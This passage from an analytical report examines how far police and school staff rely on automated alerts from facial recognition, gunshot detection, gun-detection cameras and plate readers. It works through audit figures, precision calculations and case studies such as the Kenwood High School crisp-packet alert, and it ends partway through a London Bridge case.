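Some of the Welsh officers were more sceptical. One operator lost faith in the system after a run of bad alerts, even though colleagues elsewhere in the city were making arrests with it on the same day. Disagreements between operators always ended in a stop in London, but not always in South Wales.

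But the quality of the alerts probably explains much more of the difference. For the football final, the force got its watchlist images from several European police agencies, and some were surveillance pictures of people squinting or turning their heads. Many of the resulting alerts had low scores, and operators became bored and frustrated. Rejection rates also varied between events in the same force. Operators accepted all six alerts at a Liam Gallagher concert and none of the five at a Stereophonics concert.

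In London, boredom could have the opposite effect. At the second Stratford deployment, officers waited through a ten-hour operation that produced only one alert. The software had matched a woman to someone wanted for serious firearms offences. Officers hurried to trace her with the shopping centre's cameras, but the match was wrong. Fussey and colleagues suggest that a rare alert may be harder to dismiss because officers are relieved to have something to do. This is plausible, but one alert isn't enough evidence to establish it.

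The Welsh figures are also limited because the original evaluation counted an alert as true if the operator accepted it and false if the operator rejected it. Fussey and Murray warn that this mixes up the human decision and the computer's accuracy. If an operator wrongly accepts a match, the evaluation counts it as a success for both the operator and the computer.

### Were officers wrong to look at the score?

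Trainers in South Wales told operators to ignore the similarity score and concentrate on the faces. Operators often read the scores aloud anyway, especially high ones, and in several London cases a high score tipped the decision towards a stop. Fussey and colleagues see this as one way the software framed suspicion before officers had formed their own.

An officer normally becomes suspicious after recognising someone, but a facial recognition alert gives the officer a suspicion to review. The volunteers in the face-matching experiment were in a similar position, because they saw a label together with the faces.

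The London scores were nevertheless informative. Fussey and Murray list the score for each alert at Soho and Romford. All six stops that followed a score above 0.60 were correct, compared with only two of the 11 that followed a lower score. Officers therefore had good reason to give weight to a high score, and the more serious error was to treat a score of 0.56 as much the same as one of 0.69. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine wrong stops at those deployments, along with two correct ones.

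This is hindsight based on 17 stops, and the best threshold will differ between systems and places. South Wales Police raised its threshold from 0.55 to 0.59, while London kept the supplier's recommended 0.55 throughout. The choice of threshold may have affected wrongly matched people more than anything the adjudicators did.

### What an override rate can show

The London and Welsh figures illustrate why the share of alerts that officers overrule is hard to interpret. Let p be the system's precision, a the share of correct alerts that officers reject, and b the share of false alerts that they reject. Then:

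override rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Good adjudicators have a low a and a high b, but many combinations of p, a and b can produce the same override rate.

Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers answer a set questionnaire about the case, and the software calculates a risk level, which officers can adjust. They reportedly leave it unchanged in about 95 per cent of cases, which critics cite as evidence of blind trust.

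An override rate of 5 per cent could mean that. If the software were right 60 per cent of the time and officers changed one score in 20 at random, they would be adding nothing. But if it were right 95 per cent of the time and officers corrected every error, the override rate would also be 5 per cent, and nobody could do better. (Even "right" is difficult to define here, because VioGén makes a forecast, and a woman at high risk may escape harm.)

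Officers can also be expected to change few scores because they supply the answers from which the software calculates them, so much of their judgement is already included. An officer who thinks a man is dangerous will probably have recorded the threats that led to that view. An officer who agrees with the score is therefore partly agreeing with his or her own assessment. Camera alerts are different, because the officer contributes nothing before the alert arrives.

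A high override rate is equally ambiguous, because it can come from careful officers using a poor system, as seems likely at the Champions League final, or from officers who have started ignoring a good one. To tell whether people rely on a system too much, researchers need separate figures for how often users reject its correct outputs and how often they reject its wrong ones.

### Call screeners and a faulty score

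De-Arteaga and colleagues could make that separation in the Allegheny County child welfare study described earlier because they could recalculate what the faulty scores should have been. They analysed 11,802 reports of possible abuse or neglect, some from before the county introduced the tool.

The tool labelled the highest-risk calls "mandatory", so a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. Workers investigated 66 per cent of all calls with this label, but only 57 per cent of those given it by mistake.

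The difference is modest, and workers still investigated most of the wrongly labelled calls, though not necessarily out of deference to the model. Many of the errors were small, so a call that narrowly missed the correct cut-off could still have deserved an investigation. Workers also investigated about 45 per cent of calls overall. The researchers defined an error as a departure from what the model should have calculated, not as a mistake about the child.

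Workers were much better at noticing when the score was too low than when it was too high. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. When the displayed score was too high, investigation rates differed clearly only in the top band.

This makes the study less reassuring about police alerts. A false gun alert or a wrong face match resembles a score that is too high, the kind of error the call screeners mostly missed. They may have been reluctant to ignore a warning about a child, and officers could feel the same about a warning of a gun.

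The workers had the family's records in front of them and time to look at them, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who start work after such a tool arrives will become as independent. The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. The researchers think explanations might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from consulting the original records.

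The London officers had a pair of photographs and a few seconds to compare them. With a second source of information, such as a recent address or a note that the wanted man had a scar, they might have rejected more of the 14 wrong matches. The trial can't show this, but it suggests that giving officers independent facts matters at least as much as telling them to be sceptical.

### English forces in 2025 and 2026

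Police now use live facial recognition far more often than they did during the trials, and they also use other kinds of software in their offices and control rooms. *Will AI tools make better police officers?* (Karanasios, 2026) describes research on English forces by Karanasios and Federico Iannacci that was still unpublished in March 2026. They argue that officers have to trust and mistrust a recommendation at the same time, and that software works best when officers combine it with their own operational experience. The article doesn't report how often officers depart from the software's advice, so it can't show whether they manage this balance.

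Karanasios and Iannacci also discuss an error by West Midlands Police, who used Microsoft's Copilot assistant while deciding whether to keep supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match in Birmingham in November 2025. Copilot's output included a claim about an earlier match against West Ham United that never took place. Senior officers repeated inaccurate information from Copilot at safety meetings and in evidence to members of Parliament.

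The officers had longer to make this decision than the seconds it takes someone to walk past a camera, and a football fixture is easy to look up, so time pressure can't be the only reason people use a machine's output uncritically. But a parliamentary committee found that the force had trusted information suggesting a high risk without proper scrutiny, and only some of that information came from Copilot. The officers may have been too ready to believe anything that confirmed their view of the fans, whether it came from a person or a machine.

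Fussey had no comparable callers' reports to set against the London alerts, so the same officers might have been just as quick to stop a man a shopkeeper had pointed out.

In 2021 Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens told a House of Lords committee that police should monitor how often, and in what circumstances, officers depart from a tool's advice. Such records would be more informative if forces also knew which alerts were right, including the ones officers rejected. Stopping people after rejecting their alerts, just to check their identity, would defeat the purpose of the rejection. The London force could instead have used a second list it already kept, of police staff and others involved in the trial, whose faces it used to test the cameras. If volunteers from that list and lookalikes who were not on it had walked past without the control room's knowledge, the force could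 have measured the officers' judgement as well as the software's accuracy.

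## Alert records and audits: how often the machine is right

Police forces and auditors have counted how often facial recognition and gunshot detection alerts are right, but they often publish the results in a form that is of little use to an officer who has just received one.

### One gun among a million people

In a smaller version of the earlier gun detection example, again with invented numbers, the system scans a million people in a month, one of whom has a gun. It detects 99 per cent of guns and wrongly flags one unarmed person in every 100,000. That produces about ten false alerts and, almost certainly, one true alert, a precision of about 9 per cent.

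Let π be the share of people who have a visible gun, s the share of guns the system catches, and f the share of unarmed people it wrongly flags. Then:

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

If ten people in the million had guns, about half of the same cameras' alerts would be correct. An officer who learned to trust the system there would trust it far too much in a school where guns are much rarer.

Adding a reviewer who passes on 95 per cent of true alerts and 20 per cent of false ones would raise precision to about 32 per cent, because only about two of the ten false alerts would get through. About two-thirds of the alerts that reach the police would still be wrong.

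The effect of a check is easiest to calculate with odds. Before the review, the odds that an alert is right are about 1 to 10. The reviewer passes 95 per cent of true alerts and 20 per cent of false ones, which multiplies the odds by 4.75 (0.95/0.20), to roughly 1 to 2. A second reviewer of the same ability would raise precision to about 69 per cent, but only if the two made unrelated mistakes, which they probably won't if both are looking at the same blurry image of an umbrella. To reach 90 per cent precision, a single reviewer would have to stop about 99 per cent of the false alerts.

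### Two London trials with the same error rate

Police forces that use live facial recognition usually publish false alerts as a share of all faces scanned. Two recent trials in London illustrate how little an officer can learn from this rate about whether an alert is correct.

Fixed cameras in Croydon scanned 470,000 faces between October 2025 and March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* (2026). Police made 173 arrests and recorded one false alert. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, citing information obtained by Liberty Investigates, reports that British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at busy London stations between February and July 2026 and received one alert, which was wrong.

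The trials in Croydon and at the stations each produced about one false alert for every 500,000 faces, or 0.0002 per cent. But the share of alerts that were correct was more than 99 per cent in Croydon, assuming each arrest there followed a correct alert, and zero at the stations.

One alert is too few to estimate precision, but the lack of correct alerts is unlikely to be due to chance. At the rate in Western Australia's recent trial, half a million faces would have produced about 100 correct alerts. Either very few people on the watchlist passed through the stations or the cameras missed them. The alert records can't show which, because they don't include wanted people who walked past unrecognised.

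The watchlist probably explains much of the difference between the two trials. The Metropolitan Police compare each face with a list of about 17,000 people, according to The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*. The software can mistake a passer-by for anyone on the list, so doubling the list roughly doubles the false alerts. Correct alerts increase only if the added people walk past the camera. In Croydon, police said more than 60 per cent of the people they arrested had committed their offences locally, so the camera was in a good place to find them.

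A force can therefore raise or lower precision by changing who is on the list or where the van parks, even if the software stays the same. An officer who moves from Croydon to a railway station can't assume that alerts will be equally reliable there.

The rate per face is still useful to someone deciding whether to walk past a camera, because it gives the chance of a wrongful alert on each pass. But a commuter who passes every day adds a new face to the count each time. Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* calculates that the number of scans in that trial equalled about 45 per cent of the state's population, but the number of different people scanned was presumably much smaller.

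### Nine wrong alerts in Western Australia

The Western Australian trial, which ran from 22 June to 31 October 2026, is unusually easy to check because the police published the total number of alerts. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) gives a final count of 1,380,882 faces, 292 alerts and nine incorrect alerts. The force gives the error rate as 0.00065 per cent, which is incorrect alerts as a share of all faces. As a share of all alerts, the rate is 3.1 per cent, nearly 5,000 times as high.

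The figures after three months were slightly worse. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reports 209 alerts from 905,117 faces. Eight alerts were wrong, or 0.0009 per cent of faces and 3.8 per cent of alerts. Only one of the last 83 alerts was wrong, but that could easily be chance.

A precision of 97 per cent is impressive, and it doesn't seem to depend on generous counting. The police reported 122 arrests, 146 registered sex offenders whom officers identified and spoke to, and ten people located for welfare checks. If nobody appears in two of those groups, they account for 278 of the 292 alerts. Five other alerts were counted as correct, and if all five were wrong, precision would still be 95 per cent.

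But a correct alert usually didn't lead to an arrest. Only 42 per cent of all alerts did, and half concerned registered sex offenders, many of whom were presumably just going about their day. An officer in Perth would have been right to trust the camera's identification, but not to presume that the person was wanted. The Straits Times describes a similar case in London, where officers questioned a man briefly and let him go. The alert concerned restrictions a court had placed on him, not an arrest warrant.

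Police commissioner Col Blanch said none of the nine wrong alerts ended in an arrest or a complaint, and each led to a conversation with the person, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). The lack of arrests and complaints is reassuring. But the force also says officers check every alert before taking any action, and if all nine people had to answer questions, that on-screen check stopped none of the nine mistakes.

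Blanch also compared how officers handle an alert with what they would do if a member of the public pointed out a suspect. The comparison makes sense as a procedure, since in both cases the officer should ask questions before doing anything else. It is less useful as a guide to how much officers should believe an alert, because a camera that is right 97 per cent of the time probably deserves more initial belief than a stranger with no track record.

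Civil liberties groups disputed the police's error rate. Infobae reports that Bill Rowlings, who runs Civil Liberties Australia, objected to measuring mistakes against the total number of faces. He is right about that, but he wanted to measure them against convictions instead, so that if courts convicted only half of the 122 people arrested, the error rate would be 50 per cent. Convictions don't show whether the camera was accurate, because it can correctly recognise a person on the list who turns out to be innocent.

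### London's false alerts in 2025

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, or 0.0003 per cent of faces scanned, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The deployments led to 962 arrests. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, about 99 per cent or more of the alerts were right.

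South West Londoner reached a similar figure from deployment records, reporting that the false alert rate fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025. These must be shares of alerts, since no system wrongly flags 87.5 per cent of the people who pass it. The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, because the 2020 figure may come from as few as eight alerts, seven of them false.

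The force had not published its next annual report by early November 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. In an April 2026 statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, Metropolitan Police Commissioner Sir Mark Rowley gave a slightly higher count of 12 false alerts "last year", from more than three million faces.

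| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 9 | 6.5 | 97% |
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | more than 3 million | 10 | about 3 | about 99% or more |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | about 2 | about 99% or more |
| London railway stations, February to July 2026 | more than 500,000 | 1 | about 2 | none (one alert) |

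However one counts, London's system is far more reliable than in the 2018 and 2019 trial, when most stops were of the wrong person. One likely reason is that the force now requires a higher similarity score, usually 0.64 and never less than 0.6, compared with 0.55 in the trial. The software has also changed, so the old and new scores may not be comparable.

This also changes what counts as over-reliance, because an officer who accepts nearly every alert will now usually be right. The main danger, as with other highly reliable systems, is that officers will not properly check the rare wrong alert. In the year to September 2025, officers spoke to six of the ten people the system wrongly flagged, for less than five minutes each, and did not stop the other four. Officers may have spotted those four mistakes on the screen, or they may have lost the people in the crowd, as sometimes happened in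 the older trial.

Eight of the ten people were black. The Metropolitan Police called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, as the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025) reports. Whether that is right depends on who walked past the cameras. If half of them were black, chance would produce eight or more black people among ten false alerts about one time in 18. If only a fifth were, it would do so less than one time in 10,000. By this simple calculation, the force's claim holds only if black people made up nearly half of the faces scanned. That's possible for some locations but would be surprising for London as a whole. (South West Londoner reports that almost half of the 2025 deployments were in wards with a larger black population than the London average.)

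Even a real imbalance of this kind wouldn't necessarily mean that officers should believe alerts about black people much less, because that depends on how many correct alerts were also about black people. If there were hundreds, eight wrong ones would lower the precision only slightly. The mistakes would still fall unfairly on black people, but an officer can't see that from a single alert.

### An empty street in Chicago

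A gunshot alert is much harder to check than a facial recognition match. An officer can find out whether a match is right by asking the person's name, but the sound that triggered a gunshot alert is over before anyone arrives.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covered 50,176 alerts that ShotSpotter confirmed as probable gunfire and dispatchers passed to the police between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them (9.1 per cent).

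This is the source of the "nine in ten" figure that critics of ShotSpotter often cite. The figure is uncertain because the police recorded an outcome for only 41,830 of the alerts. Officers found evidence after 10.9 per cent of those. Even if they had also found evidence after all 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome, the share across all alerts would be about 26 per cent.

An alert isn't necessarily false because officers find no evidence of gunfire at the scene. A revolver keeps its spent cartridges, for example, and officers can easily miss cartridges in long grass at night. The campaign group EFF (2021) therefore went further than the evidence when it took the finding to mean that the technology is inaccurate.

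Let p be the system's precision and e the chance that officers find evidence after real gunfire. If officers never find evidence after a false alert, then:

share of alerts with evidence = p × e

In the Inspector General's count, the product of p and e is about 0.09, which many combinations of the two would produce. If officers find evidence after one real shooting in ten, about 91 per cent of the alerts were right, but if they find it after half of them, only 18 per cent were.

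A police department could estimate e by having someone scatter spent cartridge cases at random places and sending officers to search as though answering an alert. The officers would have to be unaware that it was a test. The test would cover only one sort of evidence, but it would still narrow the range of estimates for e a great deal.

The company that makes ShotSpotter, now called SoundThinking, replied that the Inspector General had audited how police used the tool, not how well it worked. Its *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* also argues that the audit relied on incomplete data that could not be reconciled, as the Inspector General had acknowledged. Both points are fair, but the missing data are also a problem for the company's case. According to PBS, the Inspector General wrote that if the police had information showing that ShotSpotter helped, their "record-keeping practices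 are obstructing a meaningful analysis".

New York City's Comptroller, who audits city agencies, published similar figures in June 2024. In the months auditors sampled from 2022 and 2023, police confirmed a shooting after 8 to 20 per cent of ShotSpotter alerts. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 13 per cent as shootings, classed 5 per cent as unfounded, and could not confirm the remaining 82 per cent either way.

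Based on that month's records, the share of alerts that were real gunfire could be anywhere from 13 to 95 per cent, so the three groups are more informative than a single figure. The Comptroller also found that the system mostly met its contract's 90 per cent performance target, but that target covered missed shootings, not false alerts.

### The company's 97 per cent

SoundThinking says that ShotSpotter is 97 per cent accurate, which seems hard to reconcile with the Chicago finding that officers found evidence after 9 per cent of its alerts. Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021) compares the company's claim with the Chicago findings.

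Part of the answer is that evidence is hard to find, and part is how the company counts correct alerts. Critics told the Massachusetts court in Lincoln Ford's case that the company's accuracy figures treated an alert as correct unless a police customer reported a mistake. An officer who finds an empty street usually can't tell whether the alert was wrong, and reporting a mistake takes effort.

For simplicity, suppose the missing 3 per cent are all false alerts that police reported to the company. Let p be precision and r the share of false alerts that police report. Then (1 − p) × r = 0.03. If police report every false alert, precision is 97 per cent. If they report one in ten, it is 70 per cent, and at one in 20 it is 40 per cent. Unless r is known, the claim is compatible with either a very good system or a poor one.

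The 97 per cent figure is best read as an upper limit on how often alerts are right, and the 9 per cent figure as close to a lower limit. People on each side tend to present the limit that supports their case as an estimate. The true rate is probably well inside that range, but the Chicago records are not enough to estimate it more exactly.

An officer responding to an alert benefits from knowing about this uncertainty. Face matches in Perth were right about 97 per cent of the time. In Chicago, the records were consistent with gunshot alerts being either reliable or very unreliable, so an officer had no good grounds for feeling sure about one either way.

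### Are callers any better?

Suppose police find evidence of gunfire after 9 per cent of ShotSpotter alerts. To judge whether officers should trust alerts less than calls, we need to compare that figure with the share of emergency calls about gunfire that police confirm, in the same city and by the same standard. Residents also mistake fireworks for gunfire, and officers answering their calls also arrive at empty streets.

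Comparing the two rates would be more informative than either rate alone, because it removes much of the problem of missing evidence. If officers are equally likely to find evidence of a real shot whether it was reported by an alert or a call, e is the same for both sources and cancels out when one confirmation rate is divided by the other. Under that assumption, if police confirmed 9 per cent of alerts and 18 per cent of calls (invented numbers), calls would be right twice as often as alerts, though we still wouldn't know how often either was right.

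In practice, e would differ somewhat between calls and sensor alerts. People may be more likely to phone when they hear screaming or see somebody fall, and such shootings leave more evidence. A caller can also say which way a car went. But a sensor may give a more exact location than a person who heard a bang from bed, which would help officers find cartridge cases.

One shooting can produce both an alert and several calls, as happened on North Ellis Street in Peoria. If a city counts those incidents for both sources, the two rates will look more alike than they should. It would be better to compare three groups of incidents, those with only an alert, those with only calls, and those with both. Officers might find that an alert backed by a call is right far more often than either alone.

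The Chicago and New York percentages cover only alerts, so they can't show that a machine's report of gunfire is less reliable than a caller's. Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues came closer to answering that question in a partly randomised field experiment in Philadelphia, published in 2019. Police added gunshot sensors to some street cameras. The number of confirmed shootings did not rise significantly, but officers made many more trips to places where they found no evidence of a shooting.

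This suggests that the reports the sensors added were harder to confirm than those police already received, most of which presumably came from callers. It doesn't prove that the extra alerts were false. Callers may already have been reporting the shootings that left a victim or several cartridge cases, so the sensors may have added real shootings that left little evidence. Philadelphia also used a different system from ShotSpotter. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that an alert without a matching call deserves more belief than an ordinary call.

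### When past alerts become a reason for suspicion

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021) also concludes that the technology changed how some officers perceived and treated people in areas with frequent alerts. Some officers listed the number of past alerts in an area among their reasons for stopping someone, as described in the brief in the Ford case.

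Whether that is reasonable depends on the share of alerts that are right, which nobody had measured. If nine in ten are right, 20 alerts on a block in a month are good evidence of gunfire there. If only one in ten is right, about 18 of the 20 were something else, and frequent alerts could mean that the block has a noisy workshop or a lot of fireworks. That would be a reason to believe the next alert less. An officer who counts unconfirmed alerts as shootings is using the machine's unchecked output as evidence for its later alerts.

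These stop reports are about the best evidence in the records of what officers believed, but they cover a small part of police work. Only 1,056 of the 50,176 alerts, about 2 per cent, appeared to lead directly to an investigatory stop, according to The Hill's *ShotSpotter technology does little stop gun crime*. Officers could have made so few stops whether they believed every alert but often found no one to stop, or doubted every alert and went only because a dispatcher had sent them.

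The same problem affects the facial recognition figures. An officer in Perth who asked a man his name may have been 97 per cent sure, completely sure or merely curious, and the register would contain the same entry. Police forces could find out cheaply by asking a sample of officers, before they arrive, how likely they think the alert is to be right. If they also asked about callers' reports, and later recorded which alerts and reports were correct, they could compare officers' confidence in each source with its actual reliability.

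## Cases of stops and arrests that began with a machine's output

On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, held four teenagers at gunpoint after a school camera system mistook a crisp packet for a gun. School staff had dismissed the alert about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. A single case can explain how such a stop happens, which alert records rarely do, because it is possible to trace what the machine reported, what the officers heard, what evidence contradicted the alert and who could have called off the response.

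### Kenwood High School

Sixteen-year-old Taki Allen was waiting for a lift home outside Kenwood High School with three friends from football practice. Omnilert's gun detection software flagged something in his hand. A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that an employee on its monitoring team looked at the image, thought the object closely resembled a gun and forwarded the image within seconds.

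The alert reached 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the county police. The following times come from Baltimore County Public Schools, except for the dispatch time, which comes from a lawsuit the four teenagers filed in November 2026.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert for review |
| 7.05 to 7.06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police safety liaison review the alert and cancel it |
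| 7.17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who phones the local precinct |
| 7.21 p.m. | Police dispatch officers |
| 7.23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

Some news reports, including CBS News Baltimore's *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag for gun*, suggest that staff cancelled the alert only after the search. According to the school system's timeline, Omnilert's statement and the teenagers' lawsuit, staff cancelled it before the search.

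Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated how police came to respond to an alert that had been cancelled. According to The Baltimore Banner, which quotes the report, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The Inspector General found that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal said she also tried to contact safety staff. She noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

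The principal studied the picture herself rather than relying on the software alone, but doing so may have kept her from seeing that three colleagues had already judged it harmless. She was right to try to check with the safety staff, but she reported the alert without an answer from them.

The teenagers' lawyers are more critical of her. One of them, Lon Engel, says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips for gun* that she overrode the cancellation. She could have overridden it only if she knew about it, and the Inspector General says she didn't. But that account seems to rest largely on her own word, and no court has yet tested either version.

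IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that the lawsuit also quotes text messages sent after the search. The school's police officer told the principal that the object was a bag of chips, and she replied, "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking". The joke is callous, but "thanks for checking" may mean she thought she was asking someone to check a doubtful picture. If so, that doubt was gone by the time at least six police cars arrived at the school.

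### What the Kenwood officers knew

The school system says the first officer was responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". By then, the principal had messaged a police officer about the camera's alert, and that officer had phoned a precinct. If the dispatcher passed on nothing more, the officers who drove to Kenwood were acting on what sounded like a person's report of an armed suspect. The case would then show that officers weren't told the report came from a machine, rather than that they deferred to software.

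Some evidence goes against this reading. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that officers rushed to the school after receiving an Omnilert alert. The lawsuit claims that the school's police officer forwarded the picture, and that the responding officers had it but did not look at it before drawing their guns. In the body camera footage, according to The Baltimore Banner, an officer tells the boys that the cameras "pick up on things that look like guns".

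That officer spoke after the search, though, and could have learned about the camera only a minute before speaking. A recording of the dispatch, together with the text on the officers' screens, would show whether they knew about it on the way.

Even if they did know, drawing their guns doesn't prove that they believed the alert. One officer told the boys that "AI is not the best" and another swore about "Omnilerts", according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*. The plural suggests that the second officer had been sent to false alerts before. Like the London officers who stopped people whose matches they doubted, these officers may have thought the alert was probably wrong and acted on it anyway, because ignoring a real gun could be fatal.

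The police department said its officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". That defence depends on whether the alert's cancellation counts as information provided. Ten people in the department had received the alert, and Omnilert says that everyone who received it also received the cancellation. According to the lawsuit, one of the three people who cancelled the alert was a police sergeant. The department therefore had the cancellation before the principal's report, but the people who had it on their phones had no reason to expect anyone to call the precinct.

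Several people could have interrupted this sequence of events. The company's reviewer could have rejected the image. The school's police officer could have phoned the safety office before the precinct. A dispatcher who knew the report came from a camera could have asked whether anyone had reviewed it. The arriving officers could have looked at the picture, if they had it, or watched the boys from a distance.

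Looking at the picture might not have revealed the mistake. Omnilert's spokesman said that most people would see a gun in it even when they knew there wasn't one. Allen said it looked like a bag of chips. Several officers at the scene also thought it looked more like a bag, but they had just found the bag and knew what the object was. Three officials had cancelled the alert within about two minutes, which is better evidence that a careful viewer could have seen the mistake in time.

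The company blamed the error on the lighting, the colours on the packet and the way Allen held it. The Inspector General's report gives a somewhat different explanation, that the software reacted to the position and angle of his hand, with an unidentified object extending slightly beyond his fingers near his hip. If that is right, a phone or a set of keys could set off the same alert.

False alarms were common. The school system had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent of them required a call to the police. The New Republic reports this as 99 per cent false positives, which slightly overstates the figure, since staff might deal with a realistic toy gun without calling anyone. The difference hardly matters for the principal, because an alert that nobody had yet reviewed was very unlikely to need armed officers, even though this one, according to the lawsuit, had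 a confidence rating of 90 per cent.

It isn't clear that she knew this. Officials told the Inspector General that principals had received training before the system went live, but could not produce attendance records. Griffith (2026) reports in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for gun* that the students accuse the schools in their lawsuit of using the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The schools did have a protocol, under which central safety staff decided whether to call the police and principals received alerts only for information. The school system's spokeswoman first said that the principal had followed protocol, then corrected herself later in the week.

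All four teenagers are black, and Allen's grandfather believes that race played a part. The Inspector General found no bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and doesn't use race or gender. That doesn't rule out bias, because software can make more mistakes about one group without using race as an input, for example if its training images included few dark hands in poor light. Testing for this would require counting false alerts by group. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white boys. That question concerns selective adherence, and examining the software could not answer it.

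The Inspector General found that the school system lost control of the alert once police were involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The cancellation stopped the alert inside Omnilert's system but had no effect on a phone call about the same picture. The superintendent's defence that the program "did what it was supposed to do" is therefore accurate about the software and the first review, but it does not address what happened to the boys on the ground. In their lawsuit, the students seek damages and a ban on such systems in the county's schools until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts and passing on cancellations, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* page.

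### A clarinet and a missed gun

Seven weeks later, in December 2025, a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown because ZeroEyes software had flagged a clarinet as a gun. The student carrying it was wearing a military-style costume for a themed dress-up day and holding it like a rifle. A human reviewer at the company passed the alert on. Police rushed there and found no gunman, and a second look at the picture suggested that the supposed rifle might be a musical instrument.

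In Florida, the alert's source label and image both reached the responders, who could go back to them when what they found in the building didn't match the report. ZeroEyes defended the alert as the cautious choice. At both schools, a company reviewer had approved the false alert, so a customer who is told that "a human verified it" should ask what the reviewer could see and how long they looked.

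Such companies cite the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville as their reason for erring towards alerts. A 17-year-old killed a fellow student and then himself in the cafeteria, and Omnilert's software missed his gun. According to the school district, the system did send alerts when police arrived with their own weapons. Those detections were correct, but an officer who received an alert without knowing whose gun it was could have mistaken a colleague for a second attacker.

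### A motorcycle in Montana

In some cases officers clearly knew a machine was involved. On 2 August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam after a number plate reader linked her plate to a stolen vehicle. She was taking her six-year-old daughter, her younger sister and two nieces to a nail salon. Officers drew their guns and ordered everyone out, and the children lay face down in a car park. The officers handcuffed Gilliam and two of the girls, aged 12 and 17.

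The stolen vehicle was a motorcycle from Montana, but Gilliam was driving a blue SUV with Colorado plates. The camera had read her plate number correctly, unlike the camera in Denise Green's case in San Francisco. The two states had issued the same number to different vehicles, and the mistake was to assume from the number alone that Gilliam's SUV was the stolen one.

An officer who read the whole entry and looked at the vehicle would clearly have seen the wrong state and the wrong number of wheels. An ambiguous image or a split-second judgement is unlikely to explain the mistake, since officers following a car usually have time to read a screen.

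The police gave two explanations. The department suggested that the theft of Gilliam's SUV earlier that year might have contributed to the confusion. The interim chief, Vanessa Wilson, said that officers learned to treat a suspected stolen car as a high-risk stop, with guns drawn and the occupants on the ground. She apologised and said officers needed discretion to depart from that procedure when circumstances differed.

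The second explanation matters more for the question of trust. Once the officers had accepted the match, they followed a procedure that did not include checking it again. They continued even after they could see that the car was full of children. A false report from a caller who gave the same plate number could have set off the same routine, but the plate reader gave the officers a reason to start it when nobody had complained about the car.

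Prosecutors called the incident unacceptable and preventable but did not charge the officers. In 2024 the city agreed to pay the family $1.9 million.

In a Colorado case from September 2025, a police sergeant wrongly accused Chrisanna Elser of stealing a parcel from a doorstep in the small town of Bow Mar. He went to her home in Denver because plate readers had recorded her vehicle in the town around the time of the theft. He told her he had no doubt she was guilty and had video of the thief, but he would not show it to her. She offered him footage from her own vehicle, but he declined to look and gave her a court summons.

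The cameras had correctly recorded where Elser's vehicle had been, as she had visited a tailor nearby. She collected location data, video from her vehicle and pictures of what she had been wearing. The police chief eventually withdrew the summons and complimented her on her evidence.

The sergeant apparently combined an accurate record of Elser's journey with a resemblance in a doorbell video, and let his confidence in the record make him more confident in the resemblance. No software had identified her as a thief, and better plate readers would not prevent this kind of mistake. Elser also had to do the investigation herself, which would have been much harder for someone with an older car and no record of where they had been.

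### Shaun Thompson's passport

In February 2024 a facial recognition camera outside London Bridge station matched Shaun Thompson to someone on the Metropolitan Police's watchlist. Thompson, a black man in his late thirties, was going home from a volunteer shift with a group that tries to keep young people away from knife crime. Officers told him he was wanted and asked for his fingerprints.

Thompson refused to give his fingerprints but offered identity documents, including a picture of his passport. By his account, the officers kept pressing him for fingerprints and warned that they could arrest him. They let him go after 20 to 30 minutes, and he told the BBC that the passport helped to end the stop.

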